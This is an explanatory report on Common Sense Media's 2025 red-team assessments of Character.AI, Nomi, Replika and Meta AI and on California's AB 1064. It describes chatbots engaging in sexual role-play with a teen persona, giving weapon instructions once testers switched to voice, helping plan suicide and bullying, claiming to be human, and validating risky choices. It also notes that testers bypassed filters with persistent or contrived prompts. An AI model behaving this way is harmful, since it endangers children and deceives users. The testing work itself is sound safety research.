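# Stanford Brainstorm's chatbot risk assessments and California's AB 1064

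## What the assessments tested and found, April to August 2025

Common Sense Media (Common Sense), a children's advocacy group in San Francisco, publishes age ratings for media, from films to social networks. In 2025 it extended its ratings to companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting human relationship with the user, and concluded that no one under 18 should use them. Psychiatrists from Stanford School of Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation (Brainstorm) advised the group. Common Sense also sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to keep unsafe companion chatbots from minors, and offered legislators its product tests as evidence.

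Companion chatbots run on large language models, as ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots do. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a review of the app Character.AI, defines them by their primary purpose, meeting users' social needs. They use personal pronouns, describe feelings and keep up a "relationship" over many conversations. On Character.AI, users can invent characters or pick ones that other people have made, and talk to them by text or voice. The company accepts users aged 13 and over. The makers of Nomi and Replika, the other two apps in the spring tests, have rules that allow only adults.

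Common Sense ran the tests, assigned the ratings and published the results. It credits Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who founded and directs Brainstorm, and her colleague Darja Djordjevic with "input and guidance" on the Character.AI review, but does not specify which prompts or judgments they shaped. Some coverage gave Stanford the leading role, as in the title of Harrison Dupré's Futurism story, *Stanford Researchers Say No Kid Under 18 Should Be Using AI Chatbot*. This had some basis, since Vasan publicly endorsed the conclusion and The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025) describes Djordjevic as a coauthor.

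### How a product gets its rating

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the procedure. Researchers first collect the company's disclosures and the relevant literature, and map the product's features. They then write a test plan, drawing on expert advice, existing benchmarks and text from teenagers' real use of AI. That text is teenagers' only contribution to the procedure. Next, the researchers pose as teenagers who range "from curious to vulnerable to provocative" and test the product with single questions and longer exchanges. Finally, they look for patterns and choose examples to publish.

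Common Sense rates each product against eight principles, including child safety, fairness, support for human connection and responsible use of data. The risk level for each principle depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, both judged on five-step scales. Likelihood runs from "unlikely" to "expected", and consequences run from "negligible" to "severe". A harm with negligible consequences never rates above "Low", however likely it is. Only the two gravest classes of harm can reach the top level, "Unacceptable". A "significant" harm is rated "Unacceptable" if the assessors think it probable, and a "severe" one if they think it at least "infrequent", the second-lowest step on the likelihood scale.

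That last rule matters most here because a child's suicide is a severe harm, so an "Unacceptable" rating does not imply that the harm is common. Common Sense Media does not define words like "infrequent" numerically or give a rule for combining the eight levels into one overall level. By 2026 it had rewritten the page, *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, which now states that the ratings are expert judgment and not the output of a formula.

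### Character.AI, Nomi and Replika

Common Sense Media released its assessments of AI companions on April 30, 2025. Its press release, *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), names Character.AI, Nomi and Replika "and others". The Markup also lists Snapchat, but Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators* gives the number of apps as three, and the published findings cover those three.

The Character.AI review, dated April 10, is the most detailed of the documents. Testers used accounts modeled on users aged 14, 17 and 21. They took their categories from a published taxonomy of harms in human-AI relationships: harassment and violence, "relational transgressions" such as manipulation and control, misinformation, verbal abuse and hate, and substance abuse and self-harm.

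The results were more uneven than the press release suggests. The companions refused many sexual prompts from teen accounts and disputed false claims about vaccines. They generally responded to plain signs of self-harm with a suicide hotline or another suitable response, and most at first redirected talk of violence to something harmless. They failed when testers approached a subject indirectly, persisted, or switched from text to voice. In voice mode, some testers found that the protections for teen accounts seemed to disappear. Companions took part in explicit sexual role-play with an account modeled on a 14-year-old, and one gave weapon-making instructions that the text filter had just blocked. Harrison Dupré got the same instructions from a different character over a voice call, making this one of the few findings that an outsider reproduced.

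Other failures had less to do with filters. One companion supported a 14-year-old persona's decision to leave school. Another responded with enthusiasm when a tester who had been displaying symptoms of mania proposed going off alone. Every test account had several exchanges in which a companion claimed to be real or to have feelings, despite a constant on-screen notice that it was an AI. Common Sense rated Character.AI "Unacceptable" overall. It rated the app "Unacceptable" on safety, effectiveness and human connection, "High" risk on four other principles and "Moderate" on one. The principles express the organization's values and are not purely technical measures, so the app could be rated "Unacceptable" on effectiveness even though the complaint is that it works too well at forming attachments.

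Fewer published examples involve Nomi and Replika. Duffy's CNN story *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps* describes a Replika companion that told a tester to ignore friends who worried about the time spent chatting, and a Nomi companion that treated the tester's real relationship as a betrayal. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, which covers the whole category, reports that some companions engaged in sexual role-play describing underage boys, after repeated hesitation and "very minimal prodding".

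Common Sense generalized from three apps to all companion chatbots, and to similar features in products such as video games. Its first recommendation was that no one under 18 use them. It also asked developers for age assurance (methods of estimating or verifying age) that went beyond letting users type in a birthdate. Vasan's own statement was that children should stay away until there were stronger safeguards. Unlike Common Sense's first recommendation, this leaves room for a companion chatbot that is safe for a 16-year-old.

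In response, Alex Cardinell, who runs Nomi's maker, agreed that children should stay off all conversational AI apps, his own included, and said he supported stricter age checks as long as users stayed anonymous. Replika's chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, told Harrison Dupré that Replika had always been only for adults, that some people gave false information to get in, and that the company was looking for better ways to stop them. For these two apps, the failure was therefore in the age checks rather than in sexual conversation itself. All three companies relied on users to report their own age.

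Character.AI allowed teenagers to use its app. A spokesperson told Duffy that its controls were imperfect but improving, that many teenagers used the app in "incredibly positive ways", and that the company hoped Common Sense had talked to some of them. The company had not seen the full report. It had declined to fill out a disclosure form because, it said, the form asked for a large amount of proprietary information.

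Developers also tend to argue that safety testers have to work hard to produce such results. Robbie Torney, who led AI programs at Common Sense, told Pluribus News that it had been "all too easy to circumvent the guardrails". The Character.AI review supports his claim for voice mode, where testers needed no technical skill, but less so for text, where some of the prompts were contrived. One was a long instruction to drop all politeness, which seemed to weaken the filters for a while afterwards.

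### Meta AI

Meta AI is a general-purpose chatbot that also hosts companion characters, some of them made by users. It is built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and users can be as young as 13. In April, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025), Common Sense named Meta AI among the general-purpose chatbots that tended to have stricter guardrails than companion apps. In August, Common Sense rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk too.

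Common Sense Media (2025) said in an August 28, 2025 release that Meta AI had taken part in planning suicide, drug use and the bullying of other students when testers prompted it. The full text, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, also reports that the chatbot gave weight-loss advice to accounts that showed signs of an eating disorder, that it left hate speech unchallenged, and that its characters claimed to have seen the user at school. Two findings had no close counterpart in April. Meta AI's memory feature stored a persona's weight goals and brought them up in later chats, but dropped harmless facts such as her liking for history class. The filters also often blocked ordinary requests for emotional support while letting harmful exchanges through. Common Sense conceded that Meta had greatly improved its filtering of sexual content for teen accounts and that crisis resources sometimes appeared.

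Neither the release nor the assessment mentions Brainstorm. Torney told a US Senate subcommittee in September that Common Sense had worked with the lab on its chatbot testing in general, and the group named the lab again when it released its November assessment of chatbots as mental health support (Common Sense Media, 2025). It is unclear how much the lab's psychiatrists contributed to the Meta AI tests.

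According to press reports, those tests used nine teen-registered accounts over two months, but neither figure appears in the assessment. The only failure rate comes from the Senate hearing, where Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, said that only about 1 in 5 conversations with clear self-harm or suicide content triggered an appropriate crisis response. He did not give the number of conversations, so the precision of this estimate is unknown. Two successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate of appropriate responses anywhere from about 3% to 56%, at 95% confidence, while 40 in 200 would narrow that to roughly 15% to 26%. Even 56% would be a poor result for a product that a 13-year-old can open inside Instagram.

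Torney also testified that Common Sense had sent Meta its findings two business days before publication and had heard back only from crisis communications staff. Meta said repeatedly that it had fixed the problems, but on September 12 Common Sense researchers were still getting similar responses from the chatbot, including some about disordered eating. Torney added that The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and that many of the results had been independently corroborated.

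### Frequency and causation

None of these documents is a statistical study. The April and August assessments quote some prompts and replies but do not give a full list of prompts, the number of conversations or failure rates, so an outsider can retry an example but cannot repeat the test. Common Sense Media published more detail about its May 2026 assessment of therapy apps, also conducted with Brainstorm. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps.

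A test of this kind can establish that a product, as sold, is able to produce a given harmful output for an account that presents itself as a child's. One well-documented example is enough for that, and the 2025 assessments contain dozens. How often teenagers meet such outputs is another matter. Leaving aside harmful replies that come unprompted, the frequency is a product of two numbers:

share of conversations that go wrong = share in which a teenager raises the subject × failure rate once it is raised

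Because the testers raised the subject on purpose, their results give some indication of the failure rate but don't show how often real teenagers raise it. In April, Meta gave Axios an estimate that less than 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days contained sexual content. This does not contradict Torney's 1 in 5, which concerned self-harm and counted only conversations where a tester had already brought it up. Meta's figure covered all responses, including answers to routine questions. That rate allows up to 200 sexual responses per million, but Axios reported no total, so the percentage doesn't show how many there were.

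The companies have data that would show how often harmful material gets past their filters, but Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, told senators that they do not share it. He also said that his group's tests technically break the terms of service of nearly every platform it examines. He rated the cooperation of Meta, Character.AI, Replika and Nomi as low, and that of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as high. A Common Sense survey, which the group added to the companion assessment after April, found that 72% of teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. Those figures measure use of the products, not exposure to harmful outputs. Among the teenagers who used companions, 80% still spent more time with real friends than with the companions.

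The tests cannot show whether companion chatbots make young people ill. Djordjevic told The Markup that she and her coauthors believed the products could worsen depression, anxiety disorders, ADHD, bipolar disorder and psychosis. This is a clinical inference from the chatbots' outputs and what psychiatrists know about adolescent development. No one followed any patients. *Incident 1200*, the entry on Meta AI in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, notes that the evidence comes from structured testing and not from confirmed harm to an identified user. A Virginia state report on chatbots, *Supplementary Report* (2026), found little evidence so far that they cause harm at the population level, though a growing body of work links chatbot use with emotional and relational harms.

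The evidence for benefits is also thin. Researchers at Stanford's School of Education, which is separate from Brainstorm, surveyed students who used Replika and found support for the idea that it eases loneliness. The assessors objected that a month of use was too short. The Markup reported that the subjects had used the app for only one month, but according to the assessment one month was the minimum for taking part, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. The assessors' stronger objection was that the researchers collected their data in late 2021, when Replika's makers had not programmed it to initiate intimate relationships. In the 2025 tests it moved toward intimacy almost at once, even with users who had asked for a friend, so the survey's results may not apply to the newer version. A survey of people who have chosen to keep using an app also cannot by itself show that the app made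 them less lonely.

Common Sense treated study length inconsistently. It cited a four-week study, in which heavier ChatGPT users were lonelier, against a one-week experiment that reported less loneliness. It then dismissed four weeks as too short to show whether AI companions relieve loneliness.

Little was known about whether companion chatbots were safe for teenagers, so the argument for an age limit was that companies should have to establish safety first. Vasan compared the chatbots to medicines, which a company must test for safety in children before selling to them, and called Character.AI's decision to admit teenagers without first doing so "reckless".

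## How AB 1064 changed and how the assessments were used to support it, February to September 2025

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1064 on February 20, 2025. Two committees had approved it by April 29, when Assembly Judiciary voted, and Common Sense published its first companion assessments the next day. The tests therefore supported a bill that already treated companion chatbots as too dangerous for children. The Character.AI review is dated April 10, so Common Sense may have known some of the results while it was making its case to those committees.

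Between April and September, Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill from a plan for a state regulator of children's AI to one rule about companion chatbots. Common Sense, the bill's sponsor (the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it), supported it throughout.

### From a state board to a single rule

The April text, formally the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, covered any AI system that children were likely to use, that processed their personal information or that was applied to them directly. A new nine-member board would have had until January 2028 to write the rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the April 22 hearing, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the bill was modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans the riskiest. The board would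 have sorted products into four tiers by weighing the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm against the expected benefits. Common Sense's own ratings also combine likelihood and severity, but the bill counted benefits too.

The "prohibited risk" tier included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, cause a harmful ongoing emotional attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behavior. It also included systems that read children's emotions, gave them social scores, collected their biometric data for most purposes or scraped their faces from the internet. AI that graded or disciplined students, or targeted ads at children, counted as high-risk, and its developers would have had to assess it before and after release. The bill also called for a public registry, independent audits, incident reports and consumer labels.

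Even the top tier had an exception for uses strictly necessary to a child's health or safety, so the committee's staff concluded that "no AI product is truly banned under the bill." In a release welcoming the Judiciary vote, however, Common Sense Media (2025) said that the same text included "a ban on AI companions."

That description fitted the next version better. In May the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills would cost the state, approved AB 1064 after Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the board, the tiers, the audits and the labels. A later staff analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), quotes a letter in which supporters attributed the cuts to the state's "current fiscal challenges". The bill now directly prohibited anyone from producing the listed chatbots and other systems for children in California,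 and it required companies that made them for adults to take reasonable steps to keep children out. The new version would have cost less to run, but it was stricter on companion chatbots because the health-and-safety exception had been removed along with the tiers. The Assembly passed it 59-12 on June 2.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 11-1 on July 15, after Bauer-Kahan accepted further changes. She agreed to penalize developers for scraping a child's face only if they knew it was a child's, and to delete rules that required consent before a company trained AI on children's data. The second concession was smaller than it looked, because a separate clause barring any training of the listed products on children's personal information stayed in the bill until September, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025) show.

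On September 5 Bauer-Kahan removed that clause, the whistleblower protections and every product except companion chatbots, to reduce opposition and cost. Staff wrote in the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) that the deleted provisions had "raised opposition concerns". Common Sense Media's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, an undated fact sheet on the September text, puts the saving from all the amendments at several million dollars and the remaining cost in the "low hundreds of thousands". Before the last cuts, the Senate Appropriations Committee had estimated costs of up to about $500,000 for the state Department of Justice, plus unknown and possibly significant costs to the courts, which the fact sheet does not mention.

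### The "not foreseeably capable" test

Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an operator could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harmful behavior. An operator was any person, company or public agency that made such a chatbot available to users. To count as a companion chatbot, a system had to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering past interactions and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The bill exempted customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

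Bauer-Kahan took this definition largely from a New York law. It replaced the August definition, under which a chatbot had to maintain a persona that offered companionship or purported to provide therapy. The new definition depended on what a chatbot did in conversation, so it could cover a general-purpose chatbot. Assembly staff wrote that it covered the version of ChatGPT at issue in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. The September amendments narrowed the bill by dropping other kinds of AI, but made it clearer that the bill applied to ChatGPT.

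The six behaviors overlap heavily with what Common Sense had tested, though not completely.

| Behavior in the September text | Closest published test result |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating | Meta AI took part in planning suicide and drug use, and gave weight-loss advice to accounts with signs of an eating disorder |
| Offering unsupervised therapy, or discouraging a child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult | A Replika companion told a tester to ignore worried friends, which is close but not the same |
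| Encouraging a child to harm others or take part in illegal activity | Meta AI took part in planning the bullying of other students |
| Engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Character.AI companions took part in sexual role-play with an account modeled on a 14-year-old |
| Putting validation of the user above accuracy or the child's safety | A Character.AI companion supported a 14-year-old persona's decision to leave school |
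| Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the other five safeguards | No direct test, since a conversation does not reveal what a company optimized for |

The final list omitted some of the assessments' main complaints. The bill did not prohibit companions from claiming to be real or to have feelings, or from producing racial stereotypes. The largest omission was emotional attachment, which was central to Common Sense's objection to companions. The April and May texts had listed attachment as a harm in itself, but the September text mentioned it only in the introductory findings.

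The test suited the kind of evidence Common Sense had, because it depended on what a chatbot was capable of and the bill set no minimum frequency. One published example would have been enough, and after it the company could hardly have called a repetition unforeseeable. Showing that a chatbot lacks a capability is much harder, because a chatbot that passes every test might still fail on the next prompt. The bill did not define "foreseeably", so a court would have had to decide whether an output counted if a tester got it only with a long and contrived prompt.

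Until January 1, 2027, the rule would have applied only to users the operator actually knew were children. After that, the operator would have had to treat a user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. Bauer-Kahan copied this schedule from a 2024 California law on addictive social media feeds. The text did not specify whether it would be enough for users to type in a birthdate, the method Character.AI, Nomi and Replika relied on.

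The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, as well as court orders and legal fees, without proving that anyone had been harmed. A child who suffered actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

The Senate passed the final text 31-6. The Assembly then accepted the Senate's changes 60-8, and the bill cleared the legislature on September 11, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act (AB 1064)* (2025). Three Assembly members who had voted no in June (Castillo, Dixon and Sanchez) voted yes in September. The bill's narrower scope may have persuaded them, or the Raine lawsuit may have, since it became public between the two votes.

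### Advice against any use, and a bill that allowed some

Common Sense advised against any use under 18, but the September version of the bill would have let an operator offer a companion chatbot to a 13-year-old if it passed the test. These positions are compatible if no existing product could pass. Vasan had recommended something close to this conditional access, but Common Sense's own advice included no such condition.

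Common Sense's advice also became broader as the bill became narrower. In April, Jim Steyer, its founder and chief executive, contrasted companions with "better-known AI tools like ChatGPT and Claude". By August 28, he recommended that no one under 18 use any AI for companionship, including ChatGPT. Eight days later, the bill's new definition also covered general-purpose chatbots, but the bill still allowed them to serve as companions if they met the test.

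### How Common Sense used the assessments

Opponents had told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that anecdotes and press investigations were not enough to justify banning whole categories of product. Common Sense now had its own test results, and it used them to support the bill on the day it published them. *Why AI 'Companions' Are Not Kids' Friends* (Steyer, 2025) presented the findings, credited Brainstorm's experts and recommended the LEAD for Kids Act. Torney told Pluribus News that policymakers should pass laws to keep minors off AI companions.

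Steyer returned to the subject in *AI Companies’ Race for Engagement Has a Body Count* (2025) on August 28, when Common Sense released its Meta AI results. He began with a 76-year-old man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. He then cited the spring tests, the Stanford psychiatrists and the California bills. He presented the tests as evidence that the danger was general, although the man who died was a cognitively impaired adult.

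The fact sheet was aimed more directly at legislators. Under "Recommended resources for legislative staff", it links to the companion assessments and the Meta AI assessment and labels them "Joint Stanford and Common Sense research on chatbot harms". The label overstates Stanford's documented role, which was advisory on the companion tests and is unclear on the Meta AI assessment. A legislative aide who read only the fact sheet could reasonably have concluded that Stanford co-authored them all.

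In September, Assembly staff's analysis of the bill quoted a letter from its supporters. In that extract, Common Sense and its allies cited "our testing" without naming Stanford. They wrote that chatbots, "whether Meta AI, Character.AI, or others", easily produced sexual content, stereotypes and dangerous advice. The published results support this for the two named products, though less clearly for Character.AI's text mode, but the claim about "others" went beyond them. In April Steyer had said that the advice could be life-threatening "if followed". The supporters left out that condition and wrote that the advice could have a life-threatening impact on kids.

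Torney took the results to a US Senate subcommittee on September 16, when AB 1064 was awaiting the governor's decision. He named Brainstorm and described the work as "among the most comprehensive independent safety testing" of chatbots. He did not name AB 1064, but he asked Congress not to interfere with states' AI laws. He also asked it to require safety testing and public reporting of failures. Similar requirements had been removed from the California bill in May. Torney also presented new evidence that ChatGPT and the teen version of Google's Gemini had responded with encouragement when testers described symptoms of psychosis. This strengthened the case for covering general-purpose chatbots, but he presented it five days after California's legislature had finished its work on the bill.

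### What legislative staff relied on instead

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff did not mention the assessments in their analysis for July 15, eleven weeks after the first ones came out. They drew on news reports about two lawsuits against Character.AI, an *MIT Technology Review* article on addictive AI, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, which raised the possibility that users would come to rely on the model emotionally. The staff also quoted a supporting letter from Common Sense and Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, but the quoted passage does not mention the assessments either.

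The same is true of the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the September 9 briefing for senators before their vote. It repeats part of that letter, mentions several "high-profile incidents" and refers readers to the July analysis for more. In their own account of the dangers, Assembly staff cited lawsuits, press reports and an academic experiment in which a chatbot encouraged a fictional recovering addict to use drugs again. The assessments appear only in one sentence of the supporters' letter.

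The tests may still have had some influence. Legislators and their aides may have read the fact sheet or the news coverage, and a staff analysis would not record that. But these analyses do not support a claim that the legislature relied on Stanford research when it passed the bill.

On September 5, Bauer-Kahan added findings that set out the legislature's reasons for the law. They do not mention Stanford or Common Sense. One states that safeguards weaken in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. This partly matches the results of the Character.AI tests, but the text attributes it only to "research findings and industry statements".

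Common Sense's involvement is easier to see in the wording. The findings describe the harms as "not incidental but the direct result of design choices", a phrase that also appears in the supporters' letter. A sentence about companion features appearing in other chatbots is nearly identical in the findings, the letter and the fact sheet. Either the wording was copied from one text to another or the texts came from a common draft, which would be unsurprising because Common Sense sponsored the bill.

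### The lawsuits and the teen survey

One of the two cases named in the findings is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after forming what his mother, Megan Garcia, describes as a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI companion. Garcia alleges in her lawsuit that the companion made sexual advances and encouraged his suicide, and that the company failed to warn her. The Markup reported that Character.AI denied responsibility and asked a judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Garcia spoke at the California Capitol on April 8 in support of SB 243, a separate companion chatbot bill.

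Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that over several months ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him information about methods. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to ArcaMax. The suit became public less than two weeks before the September amendments.

The lawsuits added cases of identified children who had died, which the tests lacked. The tests suggested that harmful replies were not limited to a few users. Neither the lawsuits nor the tests established that a chatbot had caused a suicide. Both complaints were unproven allegations in September 2025, and the findings use "allegedly" for each case. The opening sentence of the findings is less careful, stating that companion chatbots "have already caused documented harms", including suicide.

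Common Sense relied on its national survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to show that many children were exposed to AI companions. It counted 52% as regular users, who talked to companions at least a few times a month, and 21% did so a few times a week, Government Technology reported. About a third used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that ranged from conversation practice to flirting. When Torney cited the survey to senators, he defined AI companions to include ChatGPT when people used it for emotional support, so the 72% who had tried companions is not the share of teenagers who used apps like Character.AI.

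Advocates sometimes stretched these numbers. The supporters' letter correctly reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions, but after the Senate vote Steyer said in a Common Sense Media statement that "three in four teens use AI companions". About half of teenagers used them regularly. The letter also said that roughly a third of users had negative experiences, but it included choosing to confide serious matters in AI instead of people. Teenagers who made that choice did not necessarily experience it as negative, though it may well be bad for them.

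### The coalition

In April, only a few organizations besides the bill's sponsor supported it, including the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy. The state's child psychiatrists' association had joined them by July. The Senate's September 8 list has 23 supporters, including suicide prevention, anti-trafficking and parents' groups, and six opponents, all from industry or business. Neither Stanford nor Brainstorm is on the list.

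Two weeks later, with the bill before Governor Gavin Newsom, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported that nearly 70 organizations supported it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the California Catholic Conference were also urging Newsom to sign. SB 243 was also on his desk. Common Sense had backed both bills in April but now argued that only AB 1064 would protect children.

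## Industry lobbying, the veto and SB 243, September to October 2025

While Common Sense gathered endorsements for AB 1064, trade associations representing many of the largest technology companies worked to stop it. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce; the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA); TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic; and Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help fund. The American Innovators Network, a new startup coalition led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both AB 1064 and SB 243, State Senator Steve Padilla's milder bill on companion chatbots.

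### What the opponents did and spent

CCIA (2025) set out objections on behalf of itself and four other groups in an August 18 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, wrote an op-ed that circulated in the legislature before the final votes. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, used Meta's public ad library to trace the advertising. TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen online ads against AB 1064. The American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. Over two dozen of these attacked AB 1064, including one with the claim that it would "hurt classrooms". If those ads cost about as much as the network's others, the two groups together spent around $25,000 on online ads against the bill.

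In the first half of 2025, four industry groups reported spending just under $500,000 in all on lobbying: nearly $200,000 each by TechNet and Chamber of Progress, $60,000 by CCIA and $40,000 by the American Innovators Network. Common Sense reported over $94,000 for the same period. All five groups were also working on other bills.

The third-quarter disclosures, which cover the period of the final votes, were not yet public when Lima-Strong wrote on September 23. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying the state in 2025, the most since it started in 2010, and Google spent more than $3.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spent just over $155,000 and $200,000, respectively. According to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026), Meta's and Google's spending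 jumped in the second half of the year, and both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on. The annual totals cover every issue and the full year, so they do not show what either company spent on AB 1064 or in the third quarter.

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes "a relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" before the veto. "Multimillion-dollar" is accurate for the industry's lobbying in Sacramento as a whole. It is plausible for AB 1064 alone, given the jump in spending in the second half, but the published figures do not establish it. Another widely reported figure also covers more than AB 1064. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), tech companies had spent at least $2.5 million in six months fighting the year's AI bills. The report attributed the figure to Tech Oversight California,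 an advocacy group that supported AB 1064. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, gave the same sum for tech companies' lobbying in Sacramento generally.

Bauer-Kahan said in September 2025 that she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. By February 2026, she was saying that this lobbying had cost over $1 million in the last week of the session, a figure the Daily Journal found hard to verify. She also said the lobbying had kept the bill from reaching the governor's desk, but the bill did reach it.

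Meta put more money into elections than into lobbying. In July 2025 it moved $20 million into a new committee to support state candidates who favored fewer AI regulations. This may have made legislators and the governor more wary of the company, but the money was not spent on AB 1064.

### The argument that AB 1064 would ban minors from chatbots

The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes the opponents' main argument at length. CCIA's coalition wrote that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot included general-purpose chatbots. It argued that no company could be sure such a chatbot would never engage in any of the behaviors the bill listed, because whether a reply encourages disordered eating, for example, depends on the context. Any failure could bring penalties and lawsuits, so the coalition predicted that companies would shut out everyone under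 18 and California's students would lose tutors, translation tools and help with foreign languages.

The opponents were partly right about the definition, since Assembly staff agreed that it covered at least one version of ChatGPT. Kovacevich wrote that it was hard to find an AI tool that did not fit, which was an exaggeration, at least for the final text. A translation tool, for example, may remember its user, but it does not normally ask unprompted questions about emotions, as the definition required. Bauer-Kahan had also added an exemption for customer service bots, which CCIA had requested in August.

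Under the definition, a companion chatbot also had to remember the user. Operators could therefore have switched off memory between sessions for teenagers, an option the opponents did not mention. The product would then arguably have fallen outside the definition, and it could still have helped with homework.

The harder problem was the phrase "not foreseeably capable". CCIA's coalition illustrated it with weight-loss advice. If a 16-year-old asks a chatbot how to lose weight, ordinary tips on diet and exercise would be harmless or useful for most users but could reinforce an undisclosed eating disorder. The chatbot cannot identify the users at risk, but the company can foresee that there will be some. On the opponents' reading, the company is therefore offering children a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of encouraging disordered eating, and it has broken the law before anyone is harmed.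 To be sure of complying, it would have to refuse all such questions from minors or bar minors altogether.

This reading is possible but strained, because general advice about healthy eating does not obviously "encourage" a disorder the user has shown no sign of. Still, the bill did not specify whether the user had to have shown the chatbot some sign of the disorder, and a sentence requiring this would have removed most of the difficulty. It would not have protected Meta AI, because Common Sense's test accounts had shown signs of a disorder.

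The opponents had a better case against the clause that prohibited putting validation of a user's beliefs above factual accuracy. They asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks if Santa is real, or a child who asks if a sick parent will die. Assembly staff summarized the clause as a ban on "excessive sycophancy", but "excessive" does not appear in AGORA's copy of the bill. Read literally, the clause could have prohibited a kind answer about Santa.

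The penalties gave companies reason to read the bill cautiously, because the text did not define what counted as a violation. If each child with access counted as a separate violation, penalties for 1,000 children at $25,000 each would have totaled $25 million. But that does not show that companies would have barred minors instead of building safer versions for them. Neither CCIA's August letter nor the September argument includes an example of a company that planned to leave the teenage market.

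CCIA and its allies also made a constitutional argument. In a June alert to legislators, CCIA (2025) compared AB 1064 to a California law on violent video games that the US Supreme Court struck down under the First Amendment in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* in 2011. The August letter added that 16- and 17-year-olds have especially strong rights to receive information. The comparison has some force, but the video game law restricted finished works by human authors, while AB 1064 would have restricted interactive products based on what they might generate.

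The letter's economic argument was much weaker. CCIA warned that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. It got these numbers by taking forecasts that AI will raise economic output by 1% to 15% and assuming that California would miss out on all of that growth. For that to happen, the bill would have to block most practical uses of AI in the state, but even the broader August version was aimed at products for children.

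### The supporters' reply and the test results

Bauer-Kahan told Axios, in *California's next AI chatbots fight*, that the bill targeted the most harmful features of chatbots and would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. Her office had made the same point earlier in the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*. The argument is good for dedicated tutoring programs, which would rarely have met the bill's definition, but weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because a student may do algebra and talk about a breakup in the same conversation.

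The assessments also complicate the reply, because Common Sense had reported that Meta AI and Character.AI easily produced several of the listed behaviors. If so, neither product, as it then stood, could have passed the bill's test, and their makers would have had to fix them, remove the features that made them companion chatbots or exclude minors. Stronger evidence for the bill therefore made it more plausible that the bill would at first have kept children off popular products. For Common Sense, which already opposed children's use of these products, this was a reason to pass the bill.

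The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether any company could pass the bill's test. If "not foreseeably capable" meant that no tester could get a harmful reply, probably no chatbot built on a large language model would have qualified. If it meant that a company had tested its product thoroughly and found no listed behavior it could reasonably expect when a child used it, a careful company might have passed. The assessments do not show which standard was achievable, because Common Sense was looking for failures and did not publish an example of a companion chatbot that would have passed.

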